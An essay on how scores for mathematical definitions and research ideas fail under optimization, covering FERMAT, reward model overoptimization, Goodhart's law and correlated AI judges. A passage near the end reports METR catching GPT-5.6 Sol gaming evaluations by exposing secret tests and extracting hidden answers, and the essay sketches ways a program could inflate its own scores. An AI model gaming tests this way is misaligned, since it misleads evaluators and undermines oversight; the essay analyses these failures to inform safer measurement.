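Tsoukalas and colleagues returned to HR's approach with modern tools. Their system, FERMAT, is an environment for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program takes actions and receives rewards. The *state* is a network of the definitions, conjectures and theorems the program has so far, with arrows showing which were used to make which. An action adds a definition or conjecture, or runs an automatic prover to try to settle a conjecture.

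There are nine production rules for definitions. One puts "there exists" in front of a variable, another fixes a variable at a particular value, and others repeat a function, negate a condition or count the objects that satisfy it. Starting with only zero, equality and the function that adds 1, a program can build up number theory as follows:

1. Repeat "add 1" to get addition.
2. Repeat addition to get multiplication.
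3. From "x times z is y", form "there exists a z such that x times z is y", which means that x divides y.
4. Count the x that divide y to get the number of divisors of y.
5. Fix that count at 2 to get the primes.

Four further rules make conjectures, for example that one definition implies another or that nothing satisfies a definition.

Whenever an action produces a new entity, the reward is

R = 1 if the entity is on a preset list of known ones, and R = 0 otherwise.

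For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. They range from the fact that every number divides itself to Goldbach's conjecture, and each is worth 1. A second list has 67 entries about a *finite field* with 27 elements, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

The program rarely receives this reward at the beginning, so it also needs a measure of interestingness to choose which entities to develop. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write these measures as short Python programs. They tested each measure by using it to guide the exploration, kept the ones that led to the most listed entities, and asked the model to write variants of them. This evolutionary method is called FunSearch, and their own method, EvoAbstract, adds a step in which a language model picks out useful pieces of code from the best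 measures and saves them for reuse.

The table gives the average number of listed entities found in a 60-second run from three starting points. "Minimal" is the starting point described above, and "arithmetic" also includes addition, multiplication, "divides" and a few other basics.

| Measure of interestingness | Minimal | Arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
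| HR: novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR: parsimony (few inputs) | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| HR: applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| HR: comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

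The first row, where the program chooses at random, is the control that AM lacked. Random choice finds four or five of the listed entities in number theory, so the production rules account for that many. The number found beyond that is a fair measure of what the scores contribute. The evolved measures do far better than any of HR's from the arithmetic start, and somewhat better from the minimal start.

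The results don't show that saving pieces of programs helps. EvoAbstract beats FunSearch only from the arithmetic start, by 1.57 entities, and its four runs there varied so much (a standard deviation of 10.5) that the standard error of the difference is about 5.4. From the other two starting points, it improved quickly and then stalled. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that the saved pieces made it hard for the language model to produce anything different.

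Novelty's poor result may not be a fair test of the idea. Tsoukalas and colleagues write the formula for novelty as the fraction of entities that have the same examples as the one being scored, so the least novel entities score highest. If the program selected for high scores, it was selecting for duplicates. Their comparison has no separate row for productivity, the measure most like a count of uses.

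Comprehensibility probably did well because an introductory textbook is full of concepts that take few steps to construct. It might do badly against a list drawn from a graduate course, and Tsoukalas and colleagues note that it can't lead to complex entities by itself.

### How the scores misled FERMAT

The programs that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt tended to reward entities that took many steps to build and had many connections. This gave high scores to irrelevant entities early on, even though the criteria sound like a reasonable description of important mathematics. The program then built more entities out of the irrelevant ones, and the exploration moved further and further from anything in the textbook.

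Even the best evolved measures scored equality too highly. Equality is useful at the beginning, when there is little else to build with, so a measure that scores it highly helps the program find listed concepts sooner. But the measures continued to score it highly later, and the theories filled up with redundant and empty statements. Similarly, when Mathlib was ranked by raw use, the fact that everything equals itself came second.

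Much of number theory requires the concept of primality, but by the time a run reached it, the network of other entities was so large that the program rarely took the valuable next steps. Checking every pair of definitions for equivalence would have removed many duplicates, but the prover took too long to do this as the theories grew.

The system was also much better at definitions than at theorems. In the finite field, for example, it defined the function that adds an element to itself three times but didn't conjecture that this sum is always zero, a basic fact about that field. A definition can therefore receive FERMAT's full reward even if the run never finds the theorem people wanted it for.

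### What rediscovery can show

Rewarding a program for rediscovery can show that a set of production rules can express known mathematics, and that one measure leads the program to that mathematics faster than another. The best average was only 23.98 out of 180, or about 13%, so most of an introductory textbook was still not rediscovered.

The evidence would be stronger if Tsoukalas and colleagues had tested the evolved measures on a list they had not used to select them. They selected and scored the measures on the same list, whereas nobody had fitted HR's measures to it. One could evolve a measure on half of the textbook's chapters and test it on the other half, or evolve it on number theory and test it on the finite field. A large drop in the score would suggest that the measure had adapted to the list it was evolved on.

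However, no test of this kind can measure the value of a concept that nobody has had. A list of known concepts drawn up in 1797 would not have included the Legendre symbol, so a program that invented it would have received a reward of 0, the same as for "greater than 3 and less than 10".

Scoring a program by how many listed concepts it finds penalizes it for developing new ones. Each run lasts 60 seconds, so time spent developing an unlisted concept leaves less for finding listed ones. A measure that leads the program to a valuable new concept will therefore usually score lower than one that keeps to the textbook, and evolution will discard it. Optimizing more thoroughly for the list makes the program less likely to find the new concepts its designers ultimately hope for.

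The concepts on the list may share some feature that a measure fitted to them would also detect in new concepts. Gangloff's results give some reason for doubt, because the form of a definition was a poor predictor of whether Mathlib's contributors singled it out. Some of the evolved measures also use the balance of examples and counterexamples, or the variety of rules used to build the concept, but none of this shows what people could later do with the concept.

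### Rewards that need no list

Designers can avoid the list of concepts by computing the reward from the program's own activity. The simplest reward is a point for every new state. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that this works for learning to get through a maze but not for mathematics, where only certain new states are interesting. It suggests choosing a simple, natural class of problems, such as solving equations, and rewarding the program for being able to solve them. A definition would then earn credit when it helped with problems that someone had reason to care about before the program started. Someone still has to choose the class of problems, but that is easier than listing the concepts that might help solve them.

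Several recent systems use difficulty as the reward. In *self-play*, one model invents conjectures and another tries to prove them, and the inventor earns the most reward when its conjectures are barely provable. This gives the prover a steady supply of useful exercises. But Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that, in practice, the inventor tends to produce artificially complicated theorems that aren't fundamental to anything. Adding irrelevant conditions and larger numbers can make a simple theorem harder, and the reward doesn't distinguish this kind of difficulty from the kind that interests mathematicians.

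Chen and Li propose also rewarding variety. They represent theorems as points in a network and measure how similar neighbouring theorems are by comparing how random walks spread from each. Their improved program changes its conjectures to make the collection more diverse. This should stop it from producing a thousand versions of one contrived theorem, although a collection could still be very diverse if it contained many different kinds of contrived theorems.

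*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) uses an opponent instead. One agent studies data and proposes statements, and it receives its largest reward when a statement passes a threshold for provability. A sceptical agent, which loses as much as the first one gains, chooses the data the first agent sees, so it can present counterexamples to a careless generalization. The proposing agent also gets a small bonus for longer statements, which the paper describes as a deliberately simple proxy for complexity. The agent could easily exploit this bonus by adding "and 1 = 1" to a true statement. The sceptic can't prevent this, because "1 = 1" has no counterexamples, but keeping the bonus small limits the damage.

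### Long proofs of short statements

A more sophisticated reward is the proof-to-statement ratio, which Aksenov and colleagues also suggested. *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (Patel, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) adopts it. A theorem with a high ratio should save much work, because anyone who cites its short statement can skip its long proof. According to Gangloff, the paper validates the ratio against how much a theorem helps to compress the library that contains it. This is a sensible check on whether the ratio tracks saved work, but compression is itself a proxy for value, so the two measures could agree with each other without matching mathematicians' judgments.

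The ratio has some merit here, since it ranked the theorems that mathematicians single out above others in about two thirds of Gangloff's pairs. An even simpler feature, the height of the tower of earlier results on which a theorem rests, did slightly better, at 71% to 73%. Together, all the features computable as soon as a theorem is proved reached 78% to 83%, so the ratio misses much of what they can detect.

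Gangloff gives counterexamples in which the ratio is too high or too low. Some routine calculations score highly because they take pages to establish a one-line fact. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes scores poorly because its proof is so short. A reformulation can add no new fact and still be very valuable because it shortens many proofs. Gangloff reports that Patel and colleagues themselves note that the ratio doesn't capture the value of connecting distant fields.

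The ratio also depends on what is already in the prover's library. To prove that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, a prover limited to trial division has to rule out every possible divisor up to the square root, which is about 1.5 billion, so its proof is enormous and the ratio is huge. The Lucas–Lehmer test, which works for numbers of this form, settles the question with 59 squarings. Once the library contains a proof of the test, the ratio falls sharply, even though the theorem is no less interesting than before. A good lemma or definition often has this effect on the theorems it helps to prove, so a program rewarded for high ratios can score better by avoiding the ideas that would shorten its proofs.

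Definitions cause a further problem because they have no proofs of their own. They could be given a share of the ratio of proof length to statement length for each theorem that uses them, but this would be easy to exploit. If a theorem has a statement of 30 symbols and a proof of 600, its ratio is 20. Defining S as an abbreviation for the whole statement shortens the statement to one symbol and raises the ratio to 600. Counting the body of the definition as part of the statement would undo the gain, but it would also penalize good definitions unless their length were spread over all the theorems that use them, which requires knowing how many such theorems there will be.

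### Lemma libraries that provers didn't reuse

Some programs are rewarded for solving problems and build a library of lemmas or tools along the way. If the library helps, its entries have presumably been useful, and nobody has to define interestingness. Early results seemed to support this approach. LEGO-Prover and TroVE, which builds a library of small programs, both solved more problems than versions without a library.

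*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that TroVE, like LEGO-Prover, did not directly reuse the tools it had learned. Indirect reuse, such as imitating an old lemma when writing a new one, didn't fully account for the gains in accuracy. The original claims were not unreasonable, because the researchers had compared each system with a version that lacked the library, which is the usual way to find out what a component contributes. But the two versions also differed in other ways, so the improvement could have come from something else. The paper recommends changing as little as possible in such comparisons and observing reuse directly, because accuracy alone doesn't show what caused the improvement.

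Later systems have done better. *DreamProver*, whose revised library helped it solve new inequality problems, also reports the length of its proofs. On six sets of problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, its proofs were 45% to 55% as long as those of Hilbert, a system that ran on the same language model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but had no learned library. One would expect shorter proofs if the lemmas were useful, but proof length is weaker evidence than the success rates. On four of the six sets, GPT-5.3-Codex alone produced shorter proofs than *DreamProver*, perhaps because it solved only the easier problems.

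The clearest evidence of reuse comes from a library that the prover didn't invent. *GenLimitLib* (2026) is a collection of machine-checked definitions and theorems about a problem in learning theory, in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce new ones correctly. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had 90 minutes to prove a given theorem in Lean. It always had Mathlib and five relevant papers, and in some runs also 161 files from the library. When given no informal proof, it succeeded in 40 of 50 runs with the files and 23 of 50 without them.

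The theorems that depended more heavily on existing work benefited more. For two of them, the library accounted for 91.9% and 87.3% of the relevant material the successful proofs used. The runs repeated a few theorems from one area of research, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other subjects. But if a prover reuses a well-chosen library this heavily, the low reuse in the earlier systems may have been partly due to their lemmas, although those systems also ran on much weaker models.

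## How optimization breaks a score for definitions

The scores that guided Eurisko and FERMAT failed in different ways, the first by rewarding false claims of credit and the second by overrating equality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can destroy its statistical relationship with the goal:

- *Regressional*: whoever picks the highest score also picks a lucky error.
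- *Extremal*: very high scores arise in conditions where the proxy and the goal no longer go together.
- *Causal*: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal.
- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal exploits the proxy.

The four often occur together and matter more as optimization gets stronger. The simplest way to optimize a score for definitions is to generate n candidates and keep the one that scores highest. The number n then roughly measures how hard someone is optimizing.

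### Luck in the highest score

A judge may rate one definition slightly too high because its wording happens to resemble something famous, and another too low because its notation is unfamiliar. When there are many candidates, the judge has probably rated the top scorer too high.

Let a definition's score be S = V + E, where V is its value for some fixed goal and E is the error. We measure all three from their averages, so a definition of average value has V = 0. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances a² and b². We want the average value of the definitions that score s.

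Split the value into a multiple of the score and a remainder, V = kS + R, and choose k so that R is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of V with S is a², since the error has nothing to do with the value, and the variance of S is a² + b². The covariance of R with S is therefore a² − k(a² + b²), which is zero when k = a²/(a² + b²). For quantities that jointly follow bell curves, being uncorrelated means being independent, so the score tells us nothing about R, and R averages zero. Hence

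average value of definitions that score s = s × a²/(a² + b²).

If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the values, then b² = 4a² and the fraction is 1/5, so a definition that scores 5 is worth 1 on average. The table shows the result of keeping the highest-scoring definition, in units of the standard deviation of V.

| Candidates | Average top score | Average value of the top scorer | Average value of the truly best candidate |
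|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.45 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.72 | 3.85 |

Selection helps in every row, and selecting from more candidates helps more. But the score overstates the gain by a factor of five, and the laboratory's actual gain is less than half of what it would get with a perfect judge.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can correct for it with Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by the fraction. The correction can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a familiar-looking definition might score 4 with an error variance of 3, and a strange one 6 with an error variance of 8. With a² = 1, their expected values are 4/4 = 1 and 6/9 ≈ 0.67, so the familiar one ranks higher after the correction. This is statistically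 sound, but it systematically disfavours concepts that are hard to judge because they are new.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original Goodhart's law was about. That is reasonable, since the measure still ranks definitions usefully, even if the results are worse than its user expected. But that usefulness depends on the bell curves.

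### Errors with heavy tails

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if extremes are much more common than under a bell curve. In this example, the values are the same as before, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². One definition in a hundred has an error above 10, and one in ten thousand has an error above 100. The next table gives the average value of the definitions whose scores pass a given threshold.

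| Score above | Average value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Raising the threshold helps at first, but then the gain disappears. A score of 100 could come from a definition about a hundred standard deviations better than average with an ordinary error, or from an ordinary definition with an error of about 100. The second case is rare, but the first practically never happens, so almost every definition with an enormous score is an ordinary one with an enormous error.

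Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of whatever passes the threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. This average instead grows without limit if the error has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when both tails follow power laws and the error's is thicker, the outcome is still worse, because the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

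Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could keep its original behaviour 99% of the time and produce text whose score is 10,000 too high the other 1%. Its average score would rise by 100 although its behaviour had hardly changed.

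Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models, which score a language model's answers, by running them on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The distributions of scores mostly looked like bell curves, though one test was ambiguous. A direct search for texts with very high rewards also found only modest rewards. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed too, but they doubt that errors are independent of value in practice. A judge that gives each definition a digit from 0 to 9 can't make an enormous error in any case.

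Use counts have no such ceiling. In Mathlib some declarations have tens of thousands of uses, while the average theorem has about five. Selecting for use could still work, because fruitfulness may be just as unequal. The concept of a group might be worth thousands of ordinary definitions. Selection fails at the top only if the errors are more unequal than the values. The machinery among Mathlib's most-used declarations suggests large errors there, but nobody can tell how unequal the errors and the values each are without an independent measure of value.

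### One padded definition in a thousand

A few candidates that get their scores in an unusual way can cause an extremal failure, even without unlucky errors. Suppose 999 candidates in every 1,000 behave like those in the first table, with bell-shaped errors. The remaining one is *padded*. It might be "greater than 3 and less than 10" with a hundred thousand theorems about particular numbers. It outscores every unpadded candidate but is worth no more than average.

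The chance that a batch of n candidates contains no padded definition is 0.999ⁿ. If the batch contains any, one of them wins, so the chance of choosing a padded definition is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The average value of the winner is therefore the honest value from the first table times 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is padded | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.01 |
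| 1,000 | 63% | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A laboratory that increases the number of candidate definitions from 100 to 10,000 does a hundred times as much work and ends up with a definition no better than one picked at random.

The usual test of a score, its AUROC, would not reveal the danger. It averages over all pairs of fruitful and unfruitful definitions, while an optimizer selects only the top scorer. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.900 on 1,000 definitions, of which 100 are fruitful and none are padded. Replacing one of the 900 unfruitful definitions with a padded one that outscores every fruitful one affects only one comparison in 900, so the AUROC falls to about 0.899. Yet if each definition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being padded in this way, the top scorer in a random batch of 1,000 is padded 63% of the time.

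Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of extremal failure. Padding is a *change in regime*, because the highest scores come from a different process than ordinary scores do. In *model insufficiency*, the process is the same, but the rule that people learned from ordinary cases is too simple. For example, historians might find that definitions with more downstream theorems tend to be more valuable, and fit a straight line to definitions with up to 200 theorems each. If the benefit levels off at 300, the line will greatly overestimate the value of a definition with 20,000, even if none of those theorems is padding.

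According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they appear abruptly as a system scales up. A laboratory that tried the padded example with batches of 10 would see a bad winner in about one of every hundred batches, so it could easily conclude that the score was safe and scale up the search.

### Curves that rise and fall

The best-known measurements of this pattern come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied answers to written instructions. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score, the *gold* score, as the goal. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences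 to serve as proxies, then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

They optimized in two ways, by generating n answers and keeping the proxy's favourite, and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, they found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd),

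where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, so it made a real prediction.

Because d grows very slowly with n, the gain can also decline slowly. If it peaked at n = 100, where d is about 1.9, the formula would bring it back to zero only at d = 3.8, which takes about five million candidates. The padded definitions did much more damage with far fewer candidates. How fast the value falls depends on the share of padded candidates and how completely they beat the others, so the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 is meant to illustrate the mechanism, not to predict its speed.

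The fall in the gold score also shows that lucky errors drawn from a bell curve can't be the whole explanation. If they were, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, as Gao and colleagues derive using the formula given above for definitions. So either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart failure contributed.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, the proxies did hardly better than chance. This is a problem for a judge trained on the history of definitions, which contains far fewer known winners. A modern language model may need fewer examples, because it starts with far more mathematical knowledge than the GPT-3 models in the experiment had. But a judge trained on so few examples would still make many errors that an optimizer could exploit.

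The experiment is limited because its gold judge was a model, not a person. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the goal, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. By analogy, penalizing long definitions might only lead an optimizer to exploit another weakness in the score, though nobody has tried this with definitions.

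### Copying the marks of success

Definitions that mathematicians admire often apply very generally and have many equivalent forms. A score based on these two features might work quite well among definitions that mathematicians already use, but it stops working if a program is designed to produce definitions with those features.

Equivalent forms are easy to produce. A number x is greater than 3 and less than 10 exactly when x² − 13x + 30 is negative, when x is less than 3.5 away from 6.5, and when (x − 3)(10 − x) is positive. A program could add hundreds more. These equivalences are only algebra, whereas those of a successful concept are valuable because they connect ideas that people had developed separately, and people looked for them because the concept was already useful. Generality is even easier to produce, because joining any two concepts with "or" gives one that covers more cases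 than either, as Tappenden's "milkshake or Saturn" does.

This is a *causal* failure. The features were consequences of success, or had a common cause with it, so producing them directly doesn't produce the success. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways this can happen:

- *Metric manipulation.* Someone changes the measurement itself. A program might mark all of its definitions as "main definitions" in a file's documentation.
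- *Intervening on an intermediate step.* A fruitful definition gets into textbooks, and textbooks bring it citations. A publisher that puts a useless definition into a textbook may get it the citations anyway.
- *Intervening on a shared cause.* A field with more researchers gets both more theorems and more insight out of its definitions. Hiring more researchers raises both, but the counts then say less about which definitions are good, because much of what used to connect them to value no longer varies.

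A causal failure can be harmless at first, as in the third case. Hiring the researchers may well have been worth it, but it is a mistake to keep using the old relationship between counts and value to decide what to do next.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar risk. It describes a model called Scientific Judge, which was trained to predict which of two papers had more citations from their titles, abstracts and dates. The training data contained about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and about the same time. Training raised the accuracy of the larger of the two main versions from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting only answers that stayed correct when the order of the papers was swapped. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data, its accuracy was 83.1%.

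The judge, then, is good at forecasting citations, but some of what it uses has little to do with an idea's merit. In one example, it correctly predicts that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models will get more citations than a paper on extracting information from text, and it gives the strength of Google's brand as one reason. Brands can't explain all of its accuracy, because training also improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers were linked to the same computer scientist or were closely matched by topic.

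Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge as a reward to train a second model, Scientific Thinker. This model read a paper and wrote several proposals for follow-up work, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compared every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. After training, the larger Thinker's proposals beat those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time, by majority vote of three other language models.

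The evaluation could not have detected gaming, because the three evaluators answered the same question as the judge that supplied the reward, which was which of the two papers had more citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. They defend the vote by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But nobody had written those papers to please such a judge, and Gao and colleagues' curves show how misleading accuracy on ordinary material can be once someone optimizes for the score.

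A comparison within the study gives a further reason for caution. When Tong and colleagues used a model not trained on citations as the reward, the Thinker still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. The full method won 81.5% of the time, so 23 of its 31.5 points above an even contest appeared without any citation training. The untrained judge may already have been able to recognize good proposals to some extent. Much of the improvement may also have come from writing in ways that language models favor, since one evaluator preferred a proposal from the trained model partly because it was "better-branded".

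The abstracts show that a mark of success can appear without its usual cause. In real papers, a large improvement is usually reported because someone ran an experiment that worked. The published examples from Scientific Thinker also report improvements, although no experiments had been run. The untrained model did the same, and the instructions were to write something like the abstract of a typical paper, so the reward didn't cause this. But the reward can't discourage it either. Si and colleagues found that AI-written ideas lost their lead once researchers had carried them out, which suggests that this matters.

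The study is about research ideas, but a paragraph promoting a new definition could mislead a judge in the same way.

### When the proposer also supplies the use

The failures so far can happen without anyone working against the score. An *adversarial* failure involves an agent whose goal differs from that of the people who set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had a different goal from those whom the reward leads astray. They call the second case a *cobra effect*, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras to kill.

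*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. It is broad, and with a trained program it is also hard to separate from the causal kind, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, whether or not the program has anything that should be called a goal. When a definition is scored by its later use, the score is hard to fake if strangers supply that use, but a system that writes definitions, theorems, experiments and papers can supply all of it itself.

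**Theorem counts.** A program can inflate a theorem count without obvious padding such as "4 has the property". It could define a number as *tidy* if it equals itself, prove its useful lemmas only for tidy numbers, and prove once that every number is tidy. Each later proof that applies one of the lemmas would then have to mention tidiness. The definition would have a high usage count, and also a high PageRank, because important theorems would depend on it. Deleting it would break the library, even though it contributes nothing and a person could remove it from every statement in an afternoon.

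Requiring difficult theorems helps less than it used to, because they have become cheap to prove. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an AI system, each of which solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 each, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This excludes the work people did to prepare the manuscripts. These results aren't suspicious, since mathematicians had posed the questions long before. But a count of hard theorems was difficult to inflate when each one took an expert months or years, and it is now becoming easier.

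A compression score would penalize the tidy numbers, because they make the library longer. But a program can first write a long phrase a thousand times and then define an abbreviation for it, which saves 17,977 symbols with the figures used earlier. The score then rewards the program for removing repetition it created. Scoring the definition on a library that existed beforehand prevents this, but only until the program is allowed to contribute to that library.

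**Experiments.** A proposer who also designs the test of a concept can make the concept look well supported. A program proposing a new psychological trait could write two questionnaires, one with the item "I get tense before exams" and the other with "Tests make me nervous". The scores will agree closely because the questions are nearly the same, but the agreement will look like convergent evidence. If language models also play the participants, the correlation may reflect only how such models answer questionnaires.

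An automated trial on mathematical problems removes the risk that a model will flatter the judge, but the model may still exploit the software that stores the problems, runs the prover and records the results. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

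The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating. METR warns that if future models misbehave less often in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

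A trial of a new definition has the same weaknesses. A system that found the held-out problems could design a definition around their answers, and the definition would then seem very helpful. Whoever ran the trial would have to notice this and decide how to score it. METR's table shows that this decision can affect the result more than any plausible difference between two rival definitions.

**Citations.** A program that can write papers can raise the citation counts of its own definitions by citing them. Readers might discount citations from papers that share a source, but papers by different people who all used AI systems to decide what to cite are harder to discount.

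*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such systems choose independently. Eleven models from three companies each saw randomly chosen panels of thirty real papers and picked at most ten from each. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, changed the years, and hid the journals and citation counts, so the models could not simply choose by reputation. All eleven concentrated their choices on the same narrow set of papers, far more than random selection from the same panels would have. The researchers conclude that using models from several companies is not enough to solve the problem.

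The models may have favoured the best papers, in which case their agreement would count in their favour, but the experiment has no independent measure of quality to settle this. Either way, a thousand citations chosen by such models are much closer to one opinion than to a thousand. A program that proposes definitions may also share the citing models' preferences, particularly if developers trained both on similar text. It could then describe its definitions in the way that attracts citations without anyone intending to cheat.

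The case for adoption as a measure of fruitfulness depends on users judging definitions independently. Adoption in several disciplines is weaker evidence if the same few models searched the literature for all of them.

### The missing curve for definitions

There is little direct evidence that these failures affect scores for definitions. Eurisko's heuristic is a single anecdote, and the evidence from FERMAT comes from short runs that tried to rediscover the contents of a textbook. The more careful measurements concern answers to instructions, research ideas and software tasks. Definitions might be harder to game because they leave less room for persuasive prose, or easier because their value takes longer to appear.

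An experiment like that of Gao and colleagues could settle part of the question. Researchers would have a program write 50 batches of 1,000 definitions, then use the score to choose one winner from each full batch and another from a random 100 definitions in that batch. They would test each winner in a controlled trial on problems new to the program. Generating 50,000 definitions takes little computation, and only about 100 of them would need a trial. In the padded example, the winners from the random hundreds would have an average value of 1.01, and the winners from the full batches 0.53. If a trial measured value exactly and the winners' values had a standard deviation of about 1, the difference of 0.48 would have a standard error of roughly 0.2, small enough to show that searching harder had made the results worse.

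## Safeguards and how far they help

A laboratory whose score has started to fail can change whose use of a definition it counts, which problems it tests on, when it judges the definition, how it combines scores, or how hard it searches. It can also leave the decision to experts. Each of these remedies has a drawback, usually that it takes more time, and none works against every kind of failure.

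### Users with nothing to gain

The tidy numbers looked important because the program that defined them also wrote the theorems about them. One remedy is to count only use by people or systems that did not propose the definition and do not benefit from its success. This rule targets adversarial failures, but it also removes innocent distortions such as Garfield's self-citations.

The rule reduces the amount of evidence and delays its arrival. People with nothing to gain from a definition have little reason to learn it, and the proposer usually understands it best. Dirichlet's independent use of the Legendre symbol came sixty years after Legendre introduced it.

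It is also unclear who counts as independent when the users are AI systems. Two copies of one model may work for different companies and still have the same blind spots. Statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their opinions removes as much noise as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0 this equals n, and when ρ is 1, as for exact copies, it equals 1.

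Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never rises above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

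The correlation can be higher still among strong models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. A judge related to the model it grades may also be too lenient. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), model judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they mark wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers.

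These studies measured judgments about answers, and nobody has measured the correlation for decisions to adopt a definition. If it were also about 0.4, 900 AI systems that adopted a definition would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent users. Ten research groups whose judgments correlated at 0.1 would be equivalent to about 5.3 independent users.

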